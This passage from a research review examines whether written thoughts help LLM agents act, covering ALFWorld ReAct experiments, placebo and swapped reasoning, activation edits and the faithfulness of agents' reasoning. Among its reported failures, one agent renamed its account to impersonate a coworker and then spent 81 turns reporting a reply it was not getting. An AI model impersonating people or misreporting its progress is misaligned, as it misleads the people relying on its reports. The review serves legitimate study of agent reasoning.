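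Acting should also improve the model's reasoning, because feedback from the environment can correct false assumptions. This matters because models are poor at finding their own mistakes unaided. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-horizon agents, reports that self-correction without outside feedback does not reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse.

Yao and colleagues compared how PaLM answered questions when it only reasoned and when it also searched Wikipedia. In a sample of 50 wrong answers from each method, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of failures when the model only reasoned and none when it also searched. With searching, 23% of the wrong answers came from searches that returned nothing useful, and 47% came from bad reasoning, which included repeating the same thoughts and actions. Overall accuracy was slightly lower with searching, at 27.4% against 29.4%.

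An observation can correct a plan only if the model acts on it. Wang and colleagues used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on web and research questions. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often agents correct their errors. Measuring that would require counting every contradicted assumption in both successful and failed runs and checking whether the agent's next commands changed.

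### Why the alternation might not help

A wrong thought can mislead every later step while it stays in the context. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to get information from a coworker called Alex Turner. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A correct note can also go out of date. In one of Mouseli and Moayedi's tests, a file became locked after the agent noted that it was unlocked. Without new reasoning, Qwen3-8B tried to move the file in 31 of 75 cases when the old notes were in the prompt, and in 10 when they were not. New reasoning reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. If old thoughts are the problem, deleting them after a mistake should help the agent recover more than deleting the same amount of other text would.

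Thoughts also lengthen the context, which can make the model worse at using the details that matter. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the model's numbering failed in all 20 runs, but it failed in none without that text. A list of the records already seen helped the model spot repeats but broke the numbering in every run. These results come from one small model, and larger models cope better with length. Adding neutral text as long as the agent's usual thoughts would show how much of the thoughts' benefit is lost to the added length.

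A full plan may be enough when the world is predictable. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Zhang (2026) tested agents on questions they answer by querying data. Planning everything first, and replanning only when necessary, was as accurate as reasoning at every step and used a third to half as many tokens. A kitchen with closed cabinets is less predictable because the agent can't see what is inside them. If hidden information is the main reason to alternate thought and action, a full plan should do about as well as alternating in ScienceWorld's easy mode, where all containers are already open.

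Finally, thinking takes time and computation, and *Learning When to Plan* (2025) argues that an agent should plan only when the expected gain outweighs both these and the instability caused by replanning too often. ALFWorld pauses while the model writes, but a pan on a real stove keeps heating. At 50 tokens per second, a 500-token thought takes ten seconds. Running the same tasks with the clock paused during thoughts, and again with it running, would show whether the better decisions are worth the delay.

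## Prompting experiments in ALFWorld

In 2022, Yao and colleagues gave PaLM the same ALFWorld examples with and without thoughts. The best success rate was 45% without thoughts and 71% with them, a method they called ReAct. In 2024, three researchers at Arizona State University altered the examples in other ways and concluded that the thoughts were not the reason for ReAct's success. They argued that the model mostly imitates examples that closely resemble the game it is playing.

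### PaLM with and without thoughts

Yao and colleagues made six prompts for each type of task, one for every ordered pair of its three annotated trajectories, and played the 134 unseen games with each of the six sets. The connecting program matched the examples to the game, so the prompt for a game about heating an egg contained two solved heating games. PaLM always generated its most likely continuation, so differences between runs came from the prompts.

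The table gives success rates in per cent. ReAct-IM is the version with dense, feedback-style thoughts modelled on Inner Monologue, and BUTLER is an agent that Shridhar and colleagues trained to imitate expert play.

| Agent | Pick and place | Clean | Heat | Cool | Examine under lamp | Two objects | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Number of games* | *24* | *31* | *23* | *21* | *18* | *17* | *134* |
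| ReAct, best of six | 92 | 58 | 96 | 86 | 78 | 41 | 71 |
| ReAct, average | 65 | 39 | 83 | 76 | 55 | 24 | 57 |
| Act-only, best of six | 88 | 42 | 74 | 67 | 72 | 41 | 45 |
| ReAct-IM, best of six | 62 | 68 | 87 | 57 | 39 | 33 | 53 |
| ReAct-IM, average | 55 | 59 | 60 | 55 | 23 | 24 | 48 |
| BUTLER, best of eight | 46 | 39 | 74 | 100 | 22 | 24 | 37 |

Thoughts helped with all six sets of prompts. The relative gain over the act-only agent ranged from 33% to 90% and averaged 62%. ReAct averaged 57%, so the act-only agent must have averaged roughly 35%, about 22 percentage points lower. ReAct's worst run, at 48%, beat the best act-only run.

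In one published transcript, the act-only agent needs a pepper shaker and keeps issuing commands as if one were in a sink basin, although the observation lists none. Yao and colleagues also saw act-only agents lose track of the state of the room or fail to split the goal into subgoals. These failures fit the idea that thoughts help by naming subgoals and recording progress, but Yao and colleagues found them by reading individual games and did not count how often each occurred.

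### "Best of six" and the column averages

The "best of six" figure is the score of the most successful set of prompts on the same 134 games that the researchers report. It therefore includes some luck. If an agent's true success rate is p, its score on n games has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n),

which is 4.3 points for a rate of 57% on 134 games. If six prompts were equally good and their errors independent, the best would score about five points above the true rate on average, and the worst and best would be about 11 points apart. ReAct's runs were 23 points apart, so the choice and order of exemplars made a real difference, even though every exemplar was a correct solution to the right type of task.

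The advantage of thoughts is too large to be due to chance. The best ReAct run beats the best act-only run by 26 points, with a 95% interval of about 15 to 37. This interval and those below treat the two runs as independent samples, but the agents play the same games, which usually makes the true interval somewhat narrower.

Weighted by the number of games, the task scores in ReAct's average row match its overall score of 57%, but the best-of-six scores do not match theirs. They average 75.5% for ReAct and 63.6% for act-only, while the reported overall scores are 71% and 45%. This is probably because the best score for each type of task can come from a different run, with different prompts, while the overall score comes from a single run.

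A developer who knows the type of each game, as the connecting program did here, could choose the best prompt for each type. Thoughts would then raise the success rate from about 64% to 76%, a gain of 12 points instead of 26. Choosing the best of six prompts on as few as 17 games inflates both success rates, so the average difference of about 22 points is a better estimate for a developer who can't test several prompts first.

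BUTLER's columns average 52%, well above its overall 37%, for a different reason. Shridhar and colleagues trained a separate agent on each type of task for the columns and a single agent on all types for the overall figure. The 35% given earlier for the single agent comes from a separate evaluation. ReAct was given examples of the right task type, so the separately trained agents are the fairer comparison, and ReAct's average is only about six points above theirs. Shridhar and colleagues also chose among eight training runs by their scores on training games, which gives less of an advantage than choosing by test scores. Still, PaLM needed only two solved examples, compared with 100,000 practice games for each BUTLER agent.

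### Repetitive thoughts, and a second model

The thoughts in ReAct-IM don't include the likely places for an object, when a subgoal is complete, or which subgoal comes next. ReAct-IM's best score was 53%, 18 points below ReAct's best, but their averages differ by only nine points. ReAct-IM averaged 20 points higher than ReAct on cleaning tasks but did much worse at examining objects under a lamp.

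ReAct-IM's average of 48% is higher than the best act-only run. So with PaLM, even repetitive thoughts were better than none, and more varied thoughts added a smaller gain.

Yao and colleagues also ran ReAct with GPT-3, using OpenAI's text-davinci-002 model and the prompts that had worked best for PaLM. GPT-3 won 105 of the 134 games (78.4%), against 95 for PaLM (70.9%). The researchers hadn't chosen the prompts based on GPT-3's results, so this score doesn't have the best-of-six problem. It shows that the prompts worked on a second model, but not how much the thoughts contributed, because there was no act-only run with GPT-3 to compare it with.

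### Moving all the thoughts to the start

In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) kept the commands in the exemplars but combined the thoughts into one long thought at the beginning. They reworded thoughts that depended on a later discovery. For example, "Now I find a spraybottle" became "Once I find a spraybottle", and the exemplar no longer gave the spray bottle's location in advance.

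The researchers tested two versions of GPT-3.5, as well as GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The published version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), added a later version of GPT-4 and results for act-only prompts. The GPT-3.5 models played 134 games. To save money, the researchers gave the larger models only 60, ten of each type. The last column of the table is recalculated from these numbers of games.

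| Model | Games | Act-only | ReAct | All thoughts first | Change from ReAct, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 134 | 34.3% | 27.6% | 46.6% | +19 (8 to 30) |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 134 | 44% | 50.7% | 61.9% | +11 (−1 to 23) |
| GPT-4 (0314) | 60 | – | 23.3% | 43.3% | +20 (4 to 36) |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 60 | 70.0% | 26.7% | 40.0% | +13 (−3 to 30) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60 | 43.3% | 56.6% | 50% | −7 (−24 to 11) |

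Moving the thoughts to the start helped all four OpenAI models, though two of the intervals include zero. The drop for Claude 3 Opus was four games out of 60 and could easily be chance. The results are good evidence that these models did not need thoughts between their actions, and weaker evidence that such thoughts harmed them.

The confidence intervals that Bhambri and colleagues report fit a sample of about 100 games, so they are too wide for 134 games and too narrow for 60. For GPT-4's 43.3%, they report 34% to 53%, but the interval for 60 games would be about 31% to 56%. A score of 46.6% is also impossible on 134 games, since 62 wins would be 46.3% and 63 would be 47.0%. It would fit 28 wins out of 60. With 60 games, the interval for GPT-3.5-Turbo's gain widens to between 4 and 34 points, which still excludes zero. The ReAct baseline for GPT-3.5-Instruct was 44.7% in the preprint and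 50.7% in the published version. With the lower baseline, the interval for that model's gain would clearly exclude zero too.

With the rearranged exemplars, the agent still reasons once at the start and then only acts. The experiment therefore tests the effect of interleaving reasoning with actions, but does not show whether a written plan helps.

The act-only results address that second question, and they conflict. An opening plan beat act-only prompting for both GPT-3.5 models and for Claude 3 Opus. The later GPT-4 did best without any thoughts, winning 70% of games, compared with 40% with an opening plan and 27% with ReAct. The 43-point difference between act-only and ReAct (interval 27 to 59) is too large to be chance.

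A printed example shows how thoughts can do harm. The agent has a pencil and must put it on a shelf. It decides that it needs a different shelf because shelf 1 is empty, then rejects shelf 2 because it holds a mug and looks for an empty one. After more thoughts of this kind, it concludes that it can't put the pencil anywhere in the room. An agent with the rearranged exemplars writes one plan and completes the task.

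Bhambri and colleagues also report that the command after a thought was invalid 40% of the time for GPT-3.5-Instruct and about 80% of the time for GPT-3.5-Turbo. They take this as a sign that the models can't act on their thoughts. They may be right, but checking this requires the error rate for commands that don't follow a thought, because a model that often gets the command grammar wrong would have a high error rate with or without a preceding thought.

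### Changing what the thoughts contain

The researchers then kept the thoughts between the actions but changed their content. The placebo version replaced every thought in the exemplars with general encouragement, such as "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step". Another version reversed the order of the sentences within each thought. A third added two failed commands to each exemplar, along with the reply "Nothing happens", and a fourth also explained the failures.

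| Model | ReAct | Placebo | Sentences reversed | Failures added | Failures explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.6% | 30% | 28.3% | 43.3% | 41.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 50.7% | 41% | 42.5% | 47% | 44.7% |
| GPT-4 (0314) | 23.3% | 36.6% | 30% | 50% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 26.7% | 36.6% | 30% | 60% | 36.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6% | 30% | 50% | 53.3% | 30% |

If ReAct worked because its thoughts contained useful guidance, placebo thoughts should have lowered the success rate. They did so for the two models that did best with ReAct, but not for the other three. Claude 3 Opus dropped by 27 points (16 of its 60 games), which is about three standard errors, and GPT-3.5-Instruct dropped by ten points, which could be chance. ReAct had not helped the GPT-4 models, so placebo thoughts had little benefit to remove. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the content of the thoughts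 hardly matters, but the results are compatible with content mattering for models that make use of their thoughts.

Reversing the sentences in a thought is a weak test. "Now I find a spraybottle. Next, I need to take it" becomes "Next, I need to take it. Now I find a spraybottle", which sounds odd but means much the same, and the thought stays at the same point in the game.

For the GPT-4 models, only removing thoughts altogether improved on ReAct more than the failure examples did. Yao and colleagues' exemplars contain no failed commands, so they don't show the model what to do when one fails. The failure examples supply that information. Their success shows that a better exemplar can help a model a lot, but it is little evidence about whether thoughts help.

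### Exemplars from the wrong type of task

Changing the tasks in the exemplars had the largest effects. When both exemplars showed a different type of task from the one being tested, the four models in the preprint completed between 0% and 6.6% of games, and the later GPT-4 completed 3.3%. Sampling error can't explain drops this large. Claude 3 Opus, for example, went from 34 wins in 60 games to four.

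The task types share most of their commands, so an agent that has seen how to heat an egg has also seen how to search, pick up an object and put it down. Yet when GPT-3.5-Instruct had exemplars for placing one object and had to place two, its success rate fell from 52% to 9%. Its success rate also fell when the exemplars contained more than the task required, going from 18% to 0% on simple placing tasks with heating exemplars.

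When one exemplar matched the task type and the other did not, GPT-3.5-Instruct fell from 50.7% to 17.9%, GPT-3.5-Turbo hardly changed, and Claude 3 Opus scored slightly higher, at 60%. Giving six exemplars, one for each task type, had little effect on the models whose context windows could fit them, which suggests that one relevant exemplar among six was enough.

Changing the vocabulary also hurt some models. The researchers replaced 36 names in the exemplars with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", but the simulator kept the original names. GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 1.6% and the earlier GPT-4 to 13.3%, while GPT-3.5-Instruct and Claude 3 Opus lost only a few points. This change directly tests how much a model copies, because the simulator can't carry out a command that uses a synonym from the exemplars instead of the name in the current room.

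Bhambri and colleagues conclude that ReAct succeeds because the exemplars resemble the task, and that the models imitate instead of reasoning. The evidence for the first claim is strong for these models, but it doesn't settle whether thoughts help, because exemplars and thoughts can both matter. Yao and colleagues also gave their act-only agent exemplars of the right type, and with PaLM it still did much worse than ReAct. Separating the two effects would require testing matching and non-matching exemplars, each with and without thoughts. The published tables lack one of these four combinations, non-matching exemplars without thoughts.

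A related test suggests that the dependence on matching exemplars isn't specific to interleaved thoughts. With all thoughts at the start, GPT-3.5-Turbo's score still fell from 46.6% to 10.4% when both exemplars were of the wrong type, though that was better than the 1.6% it scored with interleaved thoughts. The researchers didn't test the models without exemplars, so it is unclear whether the wrong ones misled the models or merely failed to help.

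### Newer models with one exemplar

In *ReflAct*, Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025) cite the preprint as evidence that ReAct often helps little, but their own comparison is more favourable to thoughts. They tested four models on the 134 unseen games with a single exemplar. One agent wrote only commands, another wrote a thought before every command, and a third wrote one plan at the first step and then only commands.

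| Model | Commands only | Thought before every command | One plan, then commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1% | 85.1% | 85.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3% | 53.0% | 59.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.7% | 81.3% | 81.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6% | 29.1% | 30.6% |

Thoughts helped all four models, though only the gain for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B is clearly larger than sampling error on its own. In total, the agents won 261 of 536 games with commands only, 333 with a thought before every command, and 344 with one plan.

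The last two totals agree with the finding that thoughts between actions are unnecessary in ALFWorld. Kim and colleagues' smallest model did slightly better there with an initial plan, although they suggest that weaker models struggle to retain and follow one. A likely explanation is that ALFWorld games rarely require a new plan. If a cabinet is empty, the agent goes to the next one, and a plan such as "find the cloth, wash it, put it in the bathtub" remains correct.

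These results also cast doubt on some of the low scores in the critical study. GPT-4o won no games in Bhambri and colleagues' tests, with or without thoughts, because it wrote explanations around its commands and the connecting program rejected them. The researchers kept the program strict so that all models faced the same conditions. Under Kim and colleagues' set-up, the same model won more than three-quarters of its games without thoughts. Llama 3.1 8B went from zero to between 22% and 31%. A low score can therefore result from bad play or from badly formatted replies. Formatting may also partly explain GPT-4's poor results with ReAct, but only if the thoughts themselves disrupted the format, since GPT-4 did so well with act-only prompts.

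Kim and colleagues found that the content of thoughts matters too. The agent failed some games only when it wrote thoughts. In one, it put a soap bottle back in cabinet 1 and then planned to look in the same cabinet for a soap bar, which wasn't there. The researchers instead instructed the agent to describe its current state in relation to the goal before each command, rather than plan its next action. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 85.1% to 93.3%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 29.1% to 60.5%.

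In a printed transcript of a game with this instruction, the agent is holding a lettuce at the countertop and tries to cool it with the fridge, but gets the reply "Nothing happens". The agent then writes that the command failed because it has to be at the fridge, goes there, and cools the lettuce.

The gain for the small Llama model is more than five standard errors, so the content of the thoughts clearly mattered. Prompting the model to state only its location, its goal, or both gave success rates of 21% to 30%, no better than ReAct. However, GPT-4o-mini also rewrote the exemplars' thoughts to match the new instruction, so some of the gain may come from better examples to imitate.

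### Without exemplars

Many current prompts have no exemplars. The prompts in AdaStep and *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) instead give the model a reply format and a list of admissible actions. The list partly replaces the exemplars, because the model no longer has to learn the command grammar from them.

*Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) tested OLMo3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on ALFWorld's 134 unseen games, with and without thinking before each command. The prompt listed the valid commands. The model won six games (4.5%) without thinking and 45 (33.6%) with it. Imitating the thoughts in a solved game can't explain this difference, because the prompt contained no solved games.

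The result is still limited to one model with a low success rate. Part of the 29-point difference may arise because stopping a reasoning model such as OLMo3 from thinking puts it in an unfamiliar situation. A model trained to answer directly might have a smaller drop.

Over a wider range of games, turning on one model's reasoning mode made almost no difference. *TALES* (2025), a suite of text games that includes ALFWorld, uses a prompt that contains no examples and asks for a single short command. On the leaderboard of Microsoft's *tale suite*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.5% with reasoning on and 52.1% with it off. OpenAI's o3, which always reasons, scored up to 58.7%. These scores are averages over the whole suite, which also contains much longer puzzle games such as *Zork*, so a loss elsewhere could offset an advantage in ALFWorld.

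Other recent studies ran ReAct only as a baseline, without an act-only version for comparison. Their results depend heavily on the model. In *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, won 15.6% of the unseen games before any further training. In *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), the much larger Qwen3-235B won 61%. *SGG-ReflAct* (2026) reports 80.6%, 45.5% and 29.9% for three models.

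The hardest types of task have not changed much since PaLM. Qwen3-235B won 96% of the games that required only moving one object, but 41% of those that required moving two. The best model in *SGG-ReflAct* won 92% and 59%, respectively. Both gaps would be expected if errors accumulate over longer games, although the two-object tasks also require the agent to remember where it put the first object.

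Formatting also remains a problem. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* gives no ReAct scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-R1, because both wrote malformed commands and got stuck repeating them. With a different method of generating actions, Gemini 2.5 Flash won 92% of the single-object games. The model could evidently play ALFWorld, so a score of zero under ReAct would have measured only its failure to write commands in the simulator's format.

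## Experiments that edit or remove the agent's reasoning

To test whether a particular thought leads to a particular command, researchers stop an agent just before it issues a command, change the thought it has written, and let it choose a command based on the altered record. Comparing whole games shows whether agents do better when they write thoughts, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a single thought.

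In the tomato game, the agent writes in line 16 that the tomato isn't cool yet and that the fridge comes first, and its next command is "go to fridge 1". A researcher could keep lines 1 to 15 and delete line 16, or replace it with a row of dots, a thought from another game, or a false note that the tomato is already cool, and then let the agent continue. If it heads for the microwave instead, the thought made a difference.

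If h is the history, t the original thought and t′ its replacement, the effect of the change on a command a is

P(a | h, t′) − P(a | h, t).

In this sense, a thought causes the command if replacing the thought changes the command's probability. Because h is the same in both terms, the difference can't come from anything the agent has seen or done.

Verma and colleagues changed the thoughts in the prompt's exemplars, not the thoughts the agent wrote during a game. Their agents still wrote their own thoughts in each new game, and once two agents issued different commands, they faced different situations. The experiment tests a way of prompting rather than the link between a thought and the next command, which can be tested by editing the agent's own thought.

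Much of this research is about faithfulness, which is whether the reasoning reflects the process that produced the action. Someone who reads a log to find out why the agent took the wrong tomato is assuming that the reasoning in it is faithful.

### Deleting and contradicting thoughts in ALFWorld

*Agentic Critical Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to judge commands. At each step of an expert's game, the model received the expert's command and a different one that the untrained model had proposed, in random order. It reasoned in writing, then picked one. The reward depended on whether it picked the expert's command, not on what its reasoning contained.

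The researchers then tested the original and the trained model on 400 new pairs from ALFWorld. In one condition the models reasoned freely, and in another they had to choose without reasoning. In a third, the researchers inserted a plausible argument for the wrong command as if the model had written it, and the model had to make only the final choice.

| Result | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
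| Expert's command chosen, own reasoning | 45.00% | 86.50% |
| Expert's command chosen, no reasoning | 46.25% | 80.75% |
| Expert's command chosen, wrong reasoning inserted | 2.25% | 50.75% |
| Wrong command chosen, wrong reasoning inserted | 81.75% | 28.25% |

Removing the reasoning lowered the trained model's score by about six points (95% interval roughly 1 to 11, treating the conditions as independent samples) and did not lower the original model's score. Inserting wrong reasoning lowered the trained model's score by 36 points and the original model's by 43.

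These results are compatible because deleting a thought tests whether the model needs it to reach the right command, while contradiction tests whether a thought can lead the model to a different command. Deleting a thought changes nothing if the model would have chosen the same command without it, even if a different thought would have changed that choice.

The trained model gave the expert's command in 50.75% of cases. The last two rows add up to 79%, so it gave neither of the two commands in the other 21%. When it did choose one of the two, it chose the expert's 64% of the time, so it was not guessing between them.

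Training therefore made the model much less likely to follow a bad argument. This is useful if the argument is a mistake, but it also makes the model's choice harder to predict from reading the argument.

### Separating what a thought contains from its presence

Deleting a thought removes its content and also puts the model in a different mode. In *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), Qwen3-8B followed a group conversation and decided when to speak. Without reasoning, it spoke at 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23% with reasoning.

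Cutting the agent's reasoning short changed many decisions, and replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Much of the reasoning's apparent effect therefore came from disrupting its format. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought decisions back towards the original ones, so the content also had a modest effect.

Mouseli and Moayedi found that content had a larger effect in their file task, in which the agent must work out from past events which files are locked. They took 400 saved histories per model and put different text where the thought would be. The table gives the share of move or delete attempts that broke a lock. These figures come from single saved decisions, so they are not comparable with the 22.8% from full episodes.

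| Text in place of the thought | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% (21 of 43) | 40% (21 of 52) |
| Dots, as long as the model's own reasoning | 47% (27 of 58) | 40% (21 of 53) |
| Reasoning from another episode | 82% (23 of 28) | 40% (10 of 25) |
| Accurate list of every file's lock and location | 32% (32 of 101) | 16% (20 of 128) |
| The model's own reasoning | 6% (3 of 52) | 4% (2 of 46) |

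Dots did no better than an empty space, so the length of the reasoning doesn't explain its benefit. The accurate list helped surprisingly little. Both models often moved files the list showed as locked. They also attempted more than twice as many moves, so the number of violations did not fall. The models' own reasoning probably also connected the facts to the rule about which commands were allowed.

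### Swapping thoughts between two histories

Mouseli and Moayedi also tested what happens when the model's reasoning conflicts with the history. They made two versions of a history that differed only in whether one log file was locked at the start, and had the model reason about each. Then they swapped the two pieces of reasoning.

With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 45 of 114 pairs when the file was unlocked and in none when it was locked. When the file was locked but the reasoning came from the unlocked case, the model moved it in 43 pairs. Qwen3.5-9B moved the unlocked file in 41 of 104 pairs with its own reasoning, and the locked file in 41 with reasoning from the unlocked case. Changing the history while keeping the reasoning the same changed the decision in at most two pairs. Both models acted on the reasoning even though the prompt still contained the fact that contradicted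 it.

In a harder version, a background program switched the lock once before the decision, so the model had to work out whether the file was currently locked. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 4 of 122 pairs with its own reasoning and in 39 with swapped reasoning. The swap made little difference for Qwen3.5-9B. Reasoning mainly made this model more cautious: it moved the locked file in 98 of 303 pairs without reasoning and in 7 with it. When it reasoned, it moved even the unlocked file in only 12 pairs, so the reasoning swapped in from the unlocked version rarely favored a move.

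When the researchers changed only the sentences about the lock, the decision changed in just one pair. They infer that the action depends more on the conclusions and plan in the reasoning than on any single fact. Editing one fact can therefore fail to reveal a real effect of the reasoning on the action. In the tomato game, for example, the agent might still go to the fridge after "it isn't cool yet" is changed to "it's already cool" if the thought goes on to say "Fridge first".

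### Editing text and editing hidden states

A model also represents information in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each token. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared editing the text with editing these numbers. The researchers used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in a small grid world where it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. The model received the whole map at every step. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at various points and forced it to choose a move immediately.

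In 396 cases, researchers combined the map from one decision with part of the reasoning from another decision that had led to a different move. The model gave an average probability of 60–67% to the move that the borrowed reasoning had led to, and 13–17% to the move it had originally made on that map.

The researchers could also redirect the model by adding a single sentence asserting that its second choice was correct. When the model assigned a probability below 70% to the move it would eventually make, the sentence switched its choice every time. When that probability was 95% or above, the sentence switched its choice in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

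Editing the activations had much less effect. The researchers edited the activations at up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning, where they predicted fairly well how settled the model's choice was. Adding a pattern associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random pattern. Replacing all the activations at those positions with those from another decision produced that decision's move in at most 20.8% of cases.

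Text can affect the choice only through activations, so this doesn't mean that activations matter less than text. The added sentence also named a move outright, while the edits changed the activations at only a few positions.

Other edits to activations have worked much better. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how two small reasoning models decide whether to call a tool. A simple classifier could predict the decision well from the activations before the model had written any reasoning. The researchers then added or subtracted an activation pattern associated with calling a tool while the model processed the prompt and wrote its reply. At the strongest settings, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test and the direction of the change. An unrelated pattern reversed none. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call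 Tools?* (2026) also reports an internal pattern that controls this decision and carries over to different tools and kinds of request.

In one of Esakkiraja and colleagues' examples, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available sets the volume. The unedited model explains that it can't play music. With the edited activations, the model reasons that the user must want to set the volume, and sets it to 100.

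The written reasoning may still have contributed to such reversals. Adding the pattern made Qwen3-4B call a tool in 62% of cases on one test when it reasoned first, but in 29% when it didn't. One explanation is that the added pattern changed the reasoning, which then changed the action.

### Whether the agent can correct an inserted error

In the ALFWorld, file and grid-world experiments, the model had to choose straight after the altered text. An agent that can keep reasoning may notice the error. *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) reversed the first step of an agent's reasoning about a question and let the agent continue. The final answer stayed essentially the same in 77% of 30 audited cases. In one of these, the agent started from a denial that humans cause global warming and still gave its original answer. Answers to maths questions changed much more often.

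Khanzadeh concludes that the reasoning was mostly for show. But the agent may have used its later reasoning to correct the false step, which would be a real use of reasoning. The test can't distinguish these explanations. It also covers questions that the model could often answer from memory, whereas a household agent can't know from memory what is in a closed cabinet.

### Why a causal thought can be wrong or incomplete

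The swapped reasoning in the file task was false, but it still caused the action. Causation only requires that different reasoning would have led to a different action, so an agent can follow mistaken reasoning as readily as correct reasoning.

A causal thought can also leave out the main reason for an action. Suppose an agent writes that the mug is probably in cabinet 1 and then opens cabinet 1. If changing the thought to "cabinet 4" makes it open cabinet 4, the thought is causal. But the agent may have written "cabinet 1" only because that cabinet came first in the list, a reason the thought doesn't mention. In the "Baby Shark" example, the unmentioned reason was the edit to the activations.

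An agent may also write part of its reasoning after it has settled on a choice. Okcu and colleagues found that the model's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the text clearly announced a choice, the preference had nearly always settled before the announcement, by a median of 523 tokens. The reasoning after the preference settled could still check the choice.

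A model can choose a bad action even when it has the correct information. In three failures that the researchers examined, the model correctly answered that a wall blocked its way and still chose to move into the wall.

### A stricter test for robot policies

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, July 2026) applies the idea of faithfulness to models that take camera images, write reasoning and then produce movements, using driving as the test case. The paper calls reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects how the model selects its action, so reasoning can be functional without being faithful.

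Their model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre, such as keeping to the lane, before it outputs a path. If o is the camera observation, z₁ to z_K are the reasoning steps and a is the path, a faithful model must satisfy

p(a | do(z_k = z′_k), o, z₁, …, z_{k−1}) = E[p(a | z_K)].

"Do" means that a researcher overwrites step k with z′_k, and E averages over the later steps the model then writes. The observation does not appear on the right-hand side, so it can affect the path only through the reasoning. If the researcher changes "keep to the lane" to "turn right", the car has to turn right, whatever the camera shows.

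This is a demanding standard. A car that uses the camera image directly to position itself within the lane would fail it, even if its reasoning gave the true reason for the manoeuvre. Liu and colleagues' trained model would fail a similar test whenever it did not follow the inserted argument.

Such interventions are hard to use in training, so Foutter and colleagues checked a weaker condition. They tested whether the description matched the scene, whether each later step followed from the one before, and whether the path matched both the manoeuvre and the justification. A faithful model must pass these checks, but an unfaithful model can also pass them by choosing a path without using its stated reasoning and then writing an explanation that matches.

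The researchers trained a second model to detect inconsistencies and used its scores as part of the reward in reinforcement learning. On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, the reasoning and path passed every check in 61% of cases, compared with 43% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths, but the average path error was about 4% larger. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled the second model's training data and also judged the results, so some of the gain may reflect Gemini's biases. However, its labels agreed with the majority of human annotators in 87–95% of sampled cases, depending on the check.

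The researchers also edited hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, into 66 scenes. Their model recognised the hazard and responded to it for the stated reason in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5, an existing driving model. That is about five scenes against three, a difference that could easily be chance, though the researchers describe it as a 1.6-fold improvement.

This test changed the scene and let the model write its own reasoning. If the model writes that it must brake and then brakes, the hazard may have caused both without the reasoning affecting the path. A mismatch is more informative because the path did not follow the stated decision. In one scene, the model rewarded only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down and then planned to speed up.

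### Do these results conflict with the placebo exemplars?

When Verma and colleagues put placebo thoughts containing only general encouragement in the exemplars, most of the models they tested did little worse. Such a thought contains no wrong command, so using it is closer to deleting the original thought than to contradicting it, and the result contrasts less sharply with the swapping experiments than it seems to.

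The original Qwen3-8B chose the expert's command equally often with and without reasoning, yet it followed a wrong argument in 82% of cases. Replacing a model's helpful thoughts can therefore do little harm even when the same model would follow a harmful one.

Differences between generations of models may also play a part, but the kind of training seems to matter more than the model's age. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had no special training to reason before acting, so a placebo may have affected them less. But the original Qwen3-8B, a newer model with such training, performed just as well when Liu and colleagues removed its reasoning. It came to depend slightly on reasoning only after they trained it to judge commands.

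The task matters too. Many ALFWorld steps need much less inference than the file task, so a placebo has less to spoil.

The swapping results conflict with the broader claim that the content of thoughts hardly matters, because they show that content has large effects on single decisions. They don't show how much this changes the success rate over a whole game, where an agent that takes a warm tomato to the microwave may still notice its mistake.

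None of these studies tried both placebo exemplars and edited thoughts on the same model. Researchers could test the two together by giving a current model placebo exemplars, recording the thoughts it writes in ALFWorld, and then swapping those thoughts between saved histories. If the model still wrote useful thoughts and acted on them, the agent's own thoughts would matter a great deal even though the exemplars' content mattered little.

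## Training experiments on when to reason

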